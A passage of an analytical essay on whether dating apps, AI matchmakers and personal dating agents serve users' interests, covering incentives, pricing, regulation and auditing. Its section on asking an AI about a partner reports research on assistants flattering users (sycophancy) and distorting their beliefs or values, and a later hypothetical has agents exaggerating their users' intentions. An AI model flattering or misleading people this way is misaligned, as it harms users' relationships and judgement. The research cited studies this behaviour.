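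Researchers can choose stricter measures. Belot, Kircher and Muller, in *Do the Long-term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, measured whether people in Britain found a stable job and whether their total earnings reached a set threshold. Suggesting other occupations improved both outcomes among people who searched at least once. In a Swiss trial with just over 1,250 participants, Bächli, Lalive and Pellizzari (2025), in *Helping jobseekers with recommendations based on skill profiles or past experience*, found that suggestions based on skills were particularly effective for people whose last job had suited them badly. But employment and earnings records can't show whether someone dreads going to work, and a recommender optimized for stable employment could leave a person in the wrong career for years.

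### What carries over to dating

Crowding should be at least as serious in dating, because an employer can sometimes hire two good applicants, but a woman with 500 admirers usually wants one partner. A dating app that tests a new ranking on a few users could find a large gain that disappears once every user gets the new ranking.

Likes have the same problem as job applications. A like shows that a profile was good enough, not how good a partner the person would be. CoupLink's score accounts for the Tokyo man's chances with each woman, but it can still rank a woman he would mildly enjoy meeting above one he might marry.

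Dating has no equivalent of the payroll record. Marriage and divorce registers show when some relationships began and ended, but nothing about the years between. There is also no agreed standard of success, because users of dating services want different things. By contrast, most people on unemployment benefit want work and need the money, so earnings are a reasonable first measure for nearly all of them.

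Better records of relationships would also be much more intrusive than records of earnings. Linking a job board to tax data reveals what someone earns, but linking a dating app to relationship records could reveal their sexuality, an affair or a separation they have told nobody about. Many users would reasonably refuse to take part, especially those with the most to hide, so even a careful study would have trouble measuring outcomes for that group.

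## Letting an AI matchmaker or adviser take over more of the choice

Besides sorting profiles, some dating services now pick a single person, arrange the date or suggest what to say. People also ask general AI assistants whether to stay with their partner. As software takes over more of the choice, users see fewer alternatives and tell it more about themselves.

| What the software does | What the user can still see and refuse | What the software newly learns |
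|---|---|---|
| Ranks a list | Many profiles, any of which they can reject | Their reactions to photos and profiles |
| Offers one person at a time | One profile, perhaps with a reason, but nobody to compare it with | Their values, goals and habits, from interviews or private photos |
| Arranges the date | A person, a time and a place, which they can turn down | Whether the two met, and how each felt about it |
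| Talks for the user | The outcome, and the conversation if the service shows it, but they can't take back what it said | How they talk, and how other people respond |
| Advises on staying or leaving | All of the advice, which they can ignore | The private life of a couple, including a partner who never agreed to share it |

An AI adviser can do more harm than a matchmaker, even though it leaves the final decision to the user and so may seem to take over the least. Bad advice can end a marriage, whereas a bad date wastes only an evening.

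Delegating more can also bring the software's objective closer to the user's interest, because a service that books the date can ask both people afterwards how it went.

### What the big apps have added

Tinder's Chemistry feature asks users questions and, if they allow it, examines the photos on their phones for clues to their interests and personality. It then shows them "a few highly relevant profiles each day", according to a company statement in NDTV's *Tinder Turns To AI To Keep Users Interested In Swiping*. Users can delete what the feature has inferred about them, according to ContentGrip's *Tinder leans into AI to solve swipe fatigue*. They can use this to correct its mistakes, but it doesn't show them whom the feature left out.

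Tinder first tested Chemistry in Australia. Match Group's *Form 8-K* (2026) reports that the share of Australian users who had a spark was 2% higher in December 2025 than a year earlier, after a 2% fall the year before. But the company was trying several changes there at once, so its figures don't isolate Chemistry's effect. Tinder's monthly users in Australia were still down 9%.

Hinge concentrates on the steps after the software has chosen. Its Convo Starters feature suggests opening lines, though chief executive Jackie Jantos says AI should help users express themselves rather than write for them (Christiansson (2026), in *Hinge-chefen*). Another feature lets users propose an activity and a time for a date. Nearly 9% of users adopted it in testing, according to Match Group's *MTCH Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

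Hinge is also testing a badge called Signals for people who complete their profiles, answer messages and have meaningful conversations. The software therefore rates how people treat their matches and shows the result to others. The company says early results show better dating outcomes, but it gave no figures on the call. Match Group's chief executive told investors that features like these create "new surface areas to potentially monetize later". If Hinge sold the badge, having one would no longer show that a person had made an effort.

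Bumble is building a matchmaker called Bee, which learns about users' values, goals and way of communicating through private conversations. Bee will tell both people why it paired them, according to *Dating apps are swiping left on the features that made them* (Sataua, 2026). Users can dispute the reason they are given, but OkCupid's experiment with false match scores suggests that a reason might also make them like each other more, whether or not it is true. Bumble's founder insists that Bee "is not replacing the swipe". The company has delayed the service built around Bee until early 2027, so there are no results yet.

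Edge, Grindr's new subscription tier, recommends profiles every day, recaps users' chats and adds signals about whom they might get on with. Before launching it at $120 a month, the company tested randomised prices of up to $499, according to Global Dating Insights' *Grindr Tests Premium AI EDGE Subscription Tier*. Users can switch off the AI features, and Grindr told Out, an LGBTQ magazine, that it excludes sensitive health data from them.

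A high monthly price makes the conflict of interest worse. In the earlier fixed-fee example, a successful match had to bring in more than $200 in new business before the company gained from it. Raising the price from $20 to $120 a month would raise that threshold to $1,200. The formula fits Grindr less well than most apps, because many of its users aren't looking for one partner and may stay after a good date. Since Grindr can randomise its prices, it could also randomise who gets Edge and find out whether those users meet more people they like.

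### Services that choose one person

Justin McLeod, who founded Hinge, left it at the end of 2025 to build Overtone. He wants AI to choose whom to introduce but leave the conversation to them, and says Overtone will have no swiping and no "opaque, algorithmic feeds" (DatingNews (2026)). It will use audio and video that users record of themselves. This could help because a voice may reveal some of what questionnaires miss, but nobody has yet shown that voice predicts compatibility. A user who gets one introduction also has even less chance than a Hinge user to see how the system chose it.

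Overtone has raised $18 million from investors including Match Group and, as of August 2026, planned to open in a few places later that year, according to Fullerton (2026) in *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)*. By then it had released few details about how the service would work.

Ditto, a startup for American college students, already arranges dates. Students text its chatbot about themselves and the kind of person they like, and on Wednesdays they get a message about a possible match (Business Insider's *This startup uses AI to get you on a date*). Ditto says its software simulates 1,000 possible dates before choosing one, then proposes a time and place (Global Dating Insights' *AI-Powered Dating App Ditto Gains Ground on California Campuses*). Its co-founder Allen Wang told a local television station that AI can do "like 99%" of the work of finding the right person, so users need only go on the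 theoretically best date (KTVU's *UC Berkeley dropouts launch dating service to 'kill Tinder with AI'*).

The evidence doesn't support that claim, since simulated dates have predicted matches no better than ordinary statistics. But Ditto could work well even if it were no good at matching students. If 6% of dates led to a relationship, as at Hinge, a student who went on one a week would have about a 60% chance of a relationship within a 15-week term. The true chance is probably lower, because Hinge's couples had chosen each other's profiles. Still, a few happy couples on campus would show only that students benefit from going on dates, and wouldn't show that the software is good at matching them.

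Ditto asks for feedback after each date. Date Drop, a rival that began at Stanford, sends one match a week and trains its model on which matches led to dates, according to Trend Hunter's *Date Drop By The Relationship Company Sends One Match Weekly* (2026). Both therefore collect better evidence than a record of likes. No public data seem to exist on how many lasting couples either service has produced, or how often a first date leads to a second.

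Ditto has raised $9.2 million, and its incentives will depend on how it makes that money back. A fee for each date would reward it for getting people to meet, whereas a monthly fee would bring in money even if they never did. But even with a fee for each date, Ditto would earn most from students who kept needing another one.

### What singles say they will accept

Match Group surveyed 1,000 American singles in 2026 about AI in dating. Most were comfortable with AI that polishes a profile, suggests date ideas or translates messages (Mitchell, 2026, *AI Companion Apps Are a Dating Deal-Breaker for Many Singles*). Many considered conversations written entirely by AI a deal-breaker, and a majority saw using AI companion apps, which simulate a friend or romantic partner, as a red flag.

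Mitchell gives no exact percentages, and Match Group sells the kinds of help that people approved of. The reported answers also cover only what AI writes, while several companies are moving toward having AI choose whom people meet.

People may be stricter with others than with themselves. Sataua describes a study of 37 dating app users who sent generic opening messages but dismissed matches who did the same. Many people might similarly welcome an AI that writes their messages but resent it when their date uses one.

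### Asking an AI about a partner

A general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude doesn't choose whom a user meets. But when the user asks it about a quarrel, it gets only that user's side and may simply agree. AI researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users or tell them what they want to hear.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 AI models with people giving advice. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. The researchers also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, about 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI that either flattered them or didn't.

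People who talked to the flattering AI came away about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

The experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, so it can't show whether anyone's relationship ended. Less willingness to make up isn't always a bad result, since some participants were probably in the right and some relationships are better ended. But participants were randomly assigned to the flattering AI, so people who were in the right should have been about equally common in both groups. Flattery made people more certain of their case regardless of how good it was. Newer models may flatter less than the ones in this study.

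Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at real conversations in *Who's in Charge?*. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for signs that the assistant might distort what users believed, what they valued or what they did. These are the rates for severe cases:

| What the conversation might distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| The user's beliefs about reality | about 1 in 1,300 |
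| The user's value judgements | about 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's actions | about 1 in 6,000 |

The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In some, Claude passed firm moral judgement on people it knew only from the user's account. In others, it wrote entire personal messages, which users appeared to send word for word. Someone who starts by asking for advice can therefore end up letting the assistant write their messages for them.

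Severe cases are rare, at one in 2,100 conversations, but a million conversations a day would include nearly 500 of them. The software had only the conversations to analyze, so it usually couldn't be used to determine whether the advice did harm.

Users tended to rate conversations with this potential for distortion more highly than others. But they tended to give lower ratings when they seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or sent a message that wasn't really theirs, and some said they regretted it. A rating given right after the advice would not reflect that regret.

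### An assistant with no stake in dating

The maker of a general assistant has much less reason than a dating company to keep its users single, because a user who marries still wants help with work and cooking and can keep subscribing. It might have some incentive, since people with a partner to talk to might use the assistant less.

The greater risk is that an AI adviser learns to seek approval. A thumbs-up for its advice, like a match request on a dating app, is weak evidence of how the user's life will go. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which probably weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

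A general assistant is probably better aligned with the interests of the man in Tokyo than CoupLink is when he asks whether to keep paying for CoupLink. But it may be worse than a frank friend at judging whether his girlfriend was unfair to him last night, because the friend has met her and can risk annoying him.

### An agent of one's own

If the problem is that a dating app serves its owner, an obvious remedy is software that serves only the user. According to Okta's *Introducing YOU, a New Podcast* (2019), a developer tired of swiping built an early example, Bernie, in 2014. The app swiped for Tinder users and sent their first messages, and one of its most successful opening lines was "Do you like avocados?"

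Whether such an agent is loyal to its user depends partly on who pays for it. If its only job is dating and the user pays by the month, its maker loses a customer when the user finds a partner, just as a dating app does. If dating apps pay the maker for each user the agent brings them, the maker has a reason to have it favour the apps that pay most. A success fee would reward the maker for finding the user a partner, but someone has to decide what counts as success, and a maker paid for each relationship would gain if the agent talked its user into a mediocre one.

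The agent also needs an objective. It could learn from the profiles the user likes, which would bring back the problem of revealed preferences. It could also learn from what the user says about matches afterwards, but that takes longer and encourages flattery. Even with a perfect objective, it could choose only among the people an app let it see, however many profiles it reviewed.

Letting an AI matchmaker take over more of the choice may not save time. In a small pilot of digital twins by Ye and colleagues, participants' time on conventional platforms fell from 97 minutes a day to 14, but their total time on platforms rose to 141 minutes. The new system included a game that users played by moving around their city, so they chose to spend part of that time on entertainment. The pilot also had no control group.

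### When both people have an agent

Two AI agents could compare their users' views on children, religion or where to live before either person became attached, and reveal nothing if the answers clashed. Two shy people can't easily do this themselves. The agents wouldn't need to predict attraction, and the comparison could spare people months with someone who wants a different life.

Screening by AI agents requires the agents to be honest. Suppose that 40 of 100 men want to marry and 60 want casual sex, and that a woman who wants to marry has an agent screening them. If the men's agents tell the truth, hers can rule out the 60. But if the men's agents learn that claiming to want marriage gets their users more dates, all 100 will claim it. Her agent then can't tell the men apart, and six in ten of her dates will be with men who want casual sex, the same as if she had chosen at random.

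Agents also don't give people more free evenings for dates. Suppose that 100 women each have time for two first dates a month, and 100 men share those 200 dates. If ten men get agents that write to every woman and win them six dates each, the other 90 men average about 1.6. Once every man has an agent, they average two again. A trial with only the first ten men would make the agents look very effective, as the Danish job advice did where few people got it. If everyone had an agent, the agents would help only by matching people better or by saving them time arranging dates.

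A legal duty of loyalty to the user would deal with an agent that secretly worked for an app. It wouldn't stop the agent from exaggerating to other people, and might even encourage it, because exaggerating is sometimes in the user's interest.

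## What alignment with users would require

A dating company can be aligned with its users without finding everyone an ideal partner. It has to run the best ranking available to it, by a standard of user welfare it has declared, without sacrificing the other people it shows. More exactly, let $\mathcal{R}$ be all the rankings the company could run with the data and computers it has, and let $w_i(r)$ be how well user $i$ can expect to do under ranking $r$. An aligned company chooses the ranking that solves

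$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \sum_i w_i(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_j(r) \ge b_j \ \text{ for every user } j$$

The standard behind $w$ can differ between users, since some want a spouse and others a fun evening. The company has to declare the standard in advance, because otherwise it could always find some measure by which the past year went well. The floor $b_j$ protects each person the app shows. If the floor is how well a woman would do without the app, the company can't raise the total by showing her to men who are likely to deceive her.

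A company can fall short in three ways. Suppose its best possible ranking would produce 12 lasting couples per 1,000 introductions, but its engineers haven't discovered it. The best one they know how to build would produce 10. But they judge rankings by how many long conversations they lead to, and the ranking that scores highest produces 7 couples. Management then overrules them and picks a ranking that sells more subscriptions but produces 4. Of the eight couples lost, two are due to ignorance, three to a bad measure and three to a different aim.

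If a company doesn't know which partners will suit its users, more research is needed. A success fee wouldn't have helped the psychologists who failed to predict which speed-daters would like each other. If the company is measuring the wrong thing, it can ask people how their dates went. But if it already knows which ranking is best for users and prefers another, a better survey won't change its choice. Only this last problem requires changing what the company earns or what the law allows.

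### Other ways to charge

Monthly fees reward delay unless successful users bring in enough new customers. The table shows how other ways of charging would affect revenue from the hypothetical user in the earlier example, who has a 10% chance of giving up each month. It leaves out referrals. The important comparison is across each row, from left to right.

| How the company charges her | 5% monthly chance of finding a partner | 10% | 20% |
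|---|---|---|---|
| $20 a month | $133 | $100 | $67 |
| $240 a year, in advance | $280 | $258 | $243 |
| $150 once, on joining | $150 | $150 | $150 |
| $20 a month, refunded in full if she gives up | $44 | $50 | $44 |
| $300 if she finds a partner, otherwise nothing | $100 | $150 | $200 |

Only the success fee always rewards the company for finding her a partner sooner. But someone has to prove that a relationship exists, and a couple can avoid the fee by claiming to have split up. Japanese marriage agencies commonly charge when a couple agree to marry. An engagement is easier to prove, but this fee suits only people who want marriage. The agency also gains by hurrying a hesitant couple, loses nothing if they later divorce, and has a reason to turn away people who are hard to match.

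A single joining fee removes the company's gain from delay, as personal joining fees did in Gieselmann's model. But the company is then paid before it does any work, so it can save money by doing very little, and only concern for its reputation discourages this. Users also have to pay before they know whether the app is any good.

A yearly contract weakens the company's incentive to delay a match, because someone who finds a partner in February has already paid until the following January. But the company still does best if she is single and hopeful when the contract is up for renewal. Until then, a user who thinks the app is bad can't withhold her money by leaving.

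A less obvious flaw of refunds for failure is that they can still reward delay. With a full refund, the company earns nothing from people who give up, but it earns more from a success that takes a year than from one that takes a month. If $f$ is the monthly fee and $h$ and $d$ are the monthly chances of finding a partner and of giving up, expected revenue per user is $fh/(h+d)^2$, which peaks when $h = d$. The company therefore gains from raising $h$ only until it equals $d$, after which it would earn more by slowing users' searches. Users who find a partner could also claim they had failed, and strict conditions to prevent this may produce a guarantee like Match.com's, which the FTC challenged.

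### Matchmaking by governments

A government can run a matchmaking service without this revenue. In September 2026 Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, began testing one called FirstDate on unmarried public officers aged 21 to 35. Participants complete a questionnaire, and the software gives them at most one match per round (Ang, 2026, *GovTech launches dating pilot to match public officers*). They see a compatibility score, a description and a personal note, and have three days to accept. GovTech shares contact details only if both agree, and later asks whether they met.

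The software uses the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which also assigns doctors to hospitals. In the textbook version, each man proposes to the woman he ranks highest. Each woman provisionally keeps the best proposal she has had and rejects the others, and the rejected men propose to their next choices. When the rejections stop, the pairs are "stable", meaning that no man and woman would both rather have each other than the partners they got. The men, who propose, get the best partners they could have in any stable arrangement, and the women get the worst. The result reverses if the women propose, so even a service with no profit motive has to decide which side to favour.

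In *Govt staff dating pilot* (Ang, 2026), Kenneth Tan, a psychologist at Singapore Management University, says the lack of a profit motive makes FirstDate more trustworthy. But he expects such a service only to screen out obvious mismatches and help plausible partners meet. If he is right, FirstDate's compatibility score overstates what the service can predict. GovTech has no commercial reason to exaggerate, but that doesn't help it predict who will get on.

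*Singapore is using a Nobel-winning matching formula* (Sataua, 2026) describes the pilot as a test of whether fewer choices help people connect. To find out, GovTech would need to give some participants several matches at a time and compare the results. GovTech hasn't decided whether to continue the service after the pilot.

Two older services have published some results. The Aphrodite Project, a free service that students in Singapore started in 2019, uses the same algorithm and has matched more than 107,000 people. Ang reports that about two in five met their match, and that the project has recorded 14 engagements and marriages, or about one for every 3,800 pairs. Students tend to marry years later, though, and may not report back. Tokyo's official dating app has led to at least 285 marriages since September 2024, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (2026). The man in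 Tokyo might do well to try it, but he can't tell whether his chances are better there than on CoupLink without knowing how many people joined.

Governments also have their own aims. Singapore has a record low birth rate, and a matchmaking service designed to raise it would favour young people who want children and neglect a widow of 50. In 1984 the government set up a matchmaking unit for graduates because the prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, worried about the country's future talent. The Los Angeles Times' *Singapore Helps Singles to Become Doubles* recounts how a falling birth rate and charges of elitism forced the government to add a separate service for people with less education. By contrast, GovTech says that FirstDate came out of a staff hackathon and that no other agency commissioned it. Still, its participants, who work for the government, sign in with their national digital identity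 and tell a government agency about their religion and whether they want children. GovTech avoids some of the awkwardness by never matching people from the same agency.

### Better questions and an easy exit

Some improvements need no new source of revenue. A company can ask users what they want and rank accordingly. Upward, which Match Group relaunched in 2026 as an app for people who want to marry, lets users say when they would ideally do so. An app could match two people who both hope to marry within two years, and avoid showing them someone who wants to wait ten. Users will answer honestly only if doing so doesn't lose them too many matches, so the company has to show people with unusual goals to each other instead of ranking them last for everyone.

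It can also rank by reports made after dates. In the example of the man in Tokyo, a score like CoupLink's put Emi (0.065) ahead of Aiko (0.034). Suppose reports from earlier dates suggest a 50% chance that he and Aiko would both want to meet again after a first date, and a 20% chance for him and Emi. Multiplying each score by this chance gives about 0.017 for Aiko and 0.013 for Emi, so Aiko moves to the top.

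The company could make such estimates without being able to predict compatibility, because some people are better company than their photos suggest and their dates will report this. It could also use the reports to identify people who lie about wanting marriage. But a few angry or malicious reports could unfairly keep someone from being recommended, so the company would need to give new users the benefit of the doubt and let people contest serious accusations.

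Instead of a match score, an app could show users that two people with similar records like each other's profiles about one time in five, with a note that its data can't predict whether they would enjoy a date. Given OkCupid's experiment with false scores, we should expect this message to produce fewer conversations than an unqualified 90% match score. A company that measures its success by conversations will therefore be tempted to remove the honest message.

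Finally, users should be able to pause or leave easily. Pausing should hide their profile and stop the monthly charge, so that someone who has been on three good dates with the same person can stop paying without losing her account. FirstDate lets participants deactivate their accounts and ask for their data to be removed at any time. An easy exit lowers a subscription company's short-run profits, but it also gives the company a better idea of which users stay because they want to.

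### Keeping two people apart for the general good

An app may produce more total value by preventing certain people from meeting. *Designing Approximately Optimal Search on Matching Platforms* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2021) models a platform that sets how often each type of user meets each type on the other side. The platform has a rough estimate of how well two types suit each other, but two people learn how well they suit each other only by meeting. They then leave together or keep looking, and those who keep looking risk a "life event" that takes them off the platform single. Both members of a couple get the same value from the match.

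When people want different things, an app can restrict whom they meet without hurting anyone. Suppose men and women each come in ten types, and each type suits only one type on the other side. Users meet one candidate a month on average, and life events remove them from the app at a rate of 0.1 a month. With random introductions, users also meet suitable candidates at a rate of 0.1 a month, so half of them leave with a partner. If the app introduces only suitable types, the share rises to $1/(1+0.1)$, or 91%.

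When everyone agrees about who is desirable, some people may lose. In an invented example, Ken and Mika are the most sought-after man and woman. As a couple, they would each get 10. Ken and Nao would each get 8 together, Sho and Mika would also each get 8, and Sho and Nao would each get only 1.

| | Ken | Mika | Sho | Nao | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone can meet | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 22 |
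| The app never introduces Ken to Mika | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

If all four can meet, Ken and Mika choose each other and leave Sho and Nao with a poor match. The Gale–Shapley algorithm would produce the same pairs. Keeping Ken and Mika apart leaves each of them 2 worse off and makes Sho and Nao each 7 better off. Whether separating such a pair raises the total depends on the numbers, and in Gieselmann's example, pairing like with like gave the highest total.

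Finding the best set of restrictions, or even getting arbitrarily close to it, is computationally intractable in general. But Immorlica and colleagues prove that a simple design achieves at least a quarter of the value the platform could produce if it could order people to pair up. The design divides users into separate groups so that, within each group, everyone on one side is of the same type. Dividing them up loses at most half the value, and letting people turn each other down loses at most half of what remains. In simulations, the design can do much better than this guarantee.

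The result assumes that a relationship is equally good for both people, so it doesn't cover cases such as a man who gains by deceiving a woman. It also requires the platform to know how much each type of person would value every other type, which dating companies can't reliably predict. On present evidence, a company that kept two people apart for the general good would usually be guessing.

Even with perfect knowledge, the platform would face a conflict, because a matchmaker working only for Ken would introduce him to Mika. If the four didn't know which of them they would be, they would probably all prefer the restriction, since it raises the average from 5.5 to 8. But Ken does know who he is, and he could leave for an app that would let him meet her.

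How much the platform owes Ken depends on the floor in the definition of alignment. If his floor is what he would get without the app, and that is below 8, the platform may keep the two apart. If his floor is what he would get on an app with no restrictions, the platform has to introduce them. Either floor is defensible, but a company that uses the lower one should tell people that it sometimes holds back a good match to benefit others, because otherwise Ken will reasonably believe that the app is working for him.

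### Loyalty as a legal duty

Doctors and lawyers are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to put the interests of the people who rely on them ahead of their own profit. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016) that companies that collect people's data should owe them similar duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, because users depend on these companies and reveal a great deal to them but can't see how they use that information. This describes dating apps well. Balkin wouldn't impose every duty that a doctor owes a patient, and would still let companies earn money from advertising.

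In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object to giving platforms a duty of loyalty to their users. Directors of American companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, so a second duty to users would give them conflicting obligations. They also doubt the comparison with doctors, because a platform that makes money by capturing attention has a conflict with its users built into its ordinary business. A strict duty would make that business illegal. A mild one would leave it unchanged, and they worry that it would also make dominant companies look respectable and distract lawmakers from breaking them up or restricting how they make money.

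Balkin replied that directors have to obey the law even when it reduces profits, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. Factory owners, for example, can't poison a river to raise dividends. He also sees no reason to choose between fiduciary duties and competition law. His first point seems right to me as a matter of law, but the worry about business models remains, because a court could order a dating company to be loyal and the company would still earn more the longer its users stayed single.

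A dating company also serves people whose interests may clash, which a doctor rarely does, so it can't be wholly loyal to both Ken and Nao. A narrower duty would make sense. The company could weigh one user's interests against another's by its declared standard, but could never give a user worse matches to increase its own revenue. It could avoid recommending Mika to Ken for the sake of Sho and Nao, but not to sell Ken another month's subscription. To enforce this, a court would need records of why the company chose its ranking. US senators have introduced a Data Care Act several times that would create duties like Balkin's, but Congress hasn't passed it.

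### European rules

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain in plain language the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. If users can choose between rankings, platforms must make that choice easy to find. These rules don't require the criteria to serve the user. A company that ranks people by how long they will keep subscribing could comply by disclosing this, though few companies would want to.

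Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a ranking that doesn't rely on profiling. Most dating apps appear too small for this rule, but Facebook Dating's "Not sorted" setting is an example of such an option. It removes the company's objective from the ranking, but it also discards the predictions that help users, which is why random order did so badly in Çeldir's simulations. Early in preparing new consumer rules, the Commission considered letting users opt out of algorithmic recommendations more widely, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Major technology companies and industry associations engaged in lobbying efforts*. Daters would gain more from being able to choose what the ranking maximises.

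The Digital Services Act also bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the ban leaves a gap because it excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. Despite this gap, Apple, Google, TikTok and others argued that existing laws like this one make new rules unnecessary, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*.

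The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act*, published on 11 November 2026, would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices and add rules for digital services. It would ban all businesses that deal with consumers online from using manipulative interfaces, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in cases the Commission handles itself. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only a year after they became law.

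Several parts of the proposal would affect dating apps:

- Free trials couldn't turn into paid subscriptions unless the user actively agreed, companies would have to send renewal reminders, and cancelling online would take a few clicks (Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, lists these).
- Users could switch off features that encourage compulsive use.
- Continuing to use a service would count as a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, point out.

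Consumer law could matter most for stalling, because it protects people from practices that distort their transactional decisions. If staying on an app counts as such a decision, a company that misled users about their prospects to keep them swiping could break the law even if those users never bought anything.

The off switch is weaker than it sounds because the features would stay on until users turned them off. The proposal mentions autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks that reward daily use, and regulators would have to decide whether an endless supply of profiles belongs with them. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected this, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Among respondents to its consultation who wanted EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred that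 users opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears that the settings will be confusing and annoying and will protect few people, as with cookie banners.

Still, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a proposal to protect children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, trace such design to business models that depend on engagement. If they are right, a dating company that has to remove its streaks will look for another way to keep people swiping. The off switch and the subscription rules don't cover the most powerful way to do that, which is choosing whom to show.

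### American rules

US law has no general rule on how recommender systems should rank people. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies that sell subscriptions that renew automatically online to disclose the terms, get the customer's informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. The FTC tried to go further with a "click-to-cancel" rule, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025. The Act makes it easier to cancel a dating app subscription, but it doesn't regulate how the app chooses matches for its users.

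The FTC can also act against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Deliberate stalling might qualify, since users lose months or years and can't see it happening. The FTC would have to prove that a better ranking existed and that users would have done better with it.

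Deception may be easier to prove. Hinge advertises itself as "designed to be deleted", which a court might dismiss as a slogan. But if a company declared that it ranks people by their chance of a good second date while its engineers ranked them by expected revenue, it would have made a specific false claim about something that matters to its customers. A declared standard would give the FTC something to enforce, so companies have a reason not to declare one unless the law makes them.

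## How an outsider could check whose interest the system serves

If a dating company said that it ranks people by their chance of a good second date, its users couldn't tell whether that was true. After six months on CoupLink, the man in Tokyo knows whether he has a girlfriend, but he can't find out whom he would have met under a different ranking. If he is still single, he will probably blame his photos or his luck, because he knows more about those than about the ranking.

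Even a perfectly rational user would be slow to learn whether his app is stalling. Suppose he starts out thinking the app is equally likely to be good, giving him a 10% chance of finding a partner each month, or stalling, giving him a 5% chance. He would go six months without a partner 53% of the time on the good app and 74% of the time on the stalling one, so six months without a partner should raise his suspicion that the app is stalling only from 50% to 58%. A full year without one should raise it to 66%. This assumes he knows what his chances would be on a good app, which nobody can tell him.

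Someone who could compare 1,000 such users on each app could easily tell the apps apart, because after six months about 470 would have found a partner on the good app and 265 on the stalling one.

### Credence goods

Economists have studied this problem in markets for car repairs and medical treatment. A mechanic knows more than the driver about what the car needs and can exploit the driver's ignorance. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, call something a credence good if the expert who sells it knows better than the buyer which quality the buyer needs. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) add that buyers often can't check the quality even afterwards. For example, a driver whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed a new gearbox.

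A dating app is an unusual credence good, a service whose quality buyers struggle to judge even after using it. A car mechanic can diagnose the car, but a dating company mostly can't tell who would suit whom. It does know what its software maximises and which other rankings it has tested. The app is also harder to check than a repair, because a driver can ask to see the old part but a dater can't ask to see the people the app left out.

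Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2009) tested possible remedies in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Making sellers liable for giving buyers too little greatly improved the market. Letting buyers verify what they had received made only a minor difference, as did letting sellers build a reputation. Competition pushed prices down, but without liability it didn't make the market more efficient.

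These results are a reason to doubt that reviews and rival apps will keep a dating company honest. The evidence is limited because laboratory buyers trade for only an hour or so, whereas a dating company has years to develop a bad reputation. Even so, the fourth premise of the argument for harm, that users can't detect or correct the difference, is strong for anyone acting alone. It may not hold for an outsider with access to many users' results.

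### Test accounts and donated data

An auditor can create two profiles that differ in one respect, such as whether they pay, and record whom the app shows to each. This kind of comparison works best for prices, because everyone can see the price they are offered. The nonprofit Mozilla and Consumers International exposed Tinder's personalised prices, which seemed to depend on age and other unexplained factors.

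Rankings are harder to audit with test accounts. The app learns from users' likes, so a test account that never likes anyone gets the list a new user would get. If the account does like people, it raises the hopes of real users who haven't agreed to take part. Dating companies also try to remove fake profiles, and may remove the auditor's. Above all, test accounts can show whether the app treats people differently but not whether it helps them, because fake profiles can't form relationships.

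Real users can donate their own records instead. If several thousand did so, an auditor could see when their likes and matches arrived, and whether matches became rarer after people started paying. But a user's download doesn't show whom the app left out, and the Irish regulator found that Tinder's download tool omitted some of the user's own data. People who are suspicious of the app are also more likely to donate, and their records include messages from people who never agreed to share them.

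### Changing the ranking without the company's help

Researchers can replace a platform's ranking as well as observe it. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) did this on Facebook, Reddit and X in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. Each time they opened one of the sites, the extension sent the top 30 to 50 posts in their feed to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep the platform's own ranking or get one of five alternatives, and ran the experiment for six months around the 2024 US election.

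On average, the alternative rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. People reported slightly worse experiences on the sites, and their well-being didn't detectably change. The effects are small, but the experiment measured how the rankings affected both users and engagement, and an auditor needs both measurements to see whether users' interests conflict with engagement.

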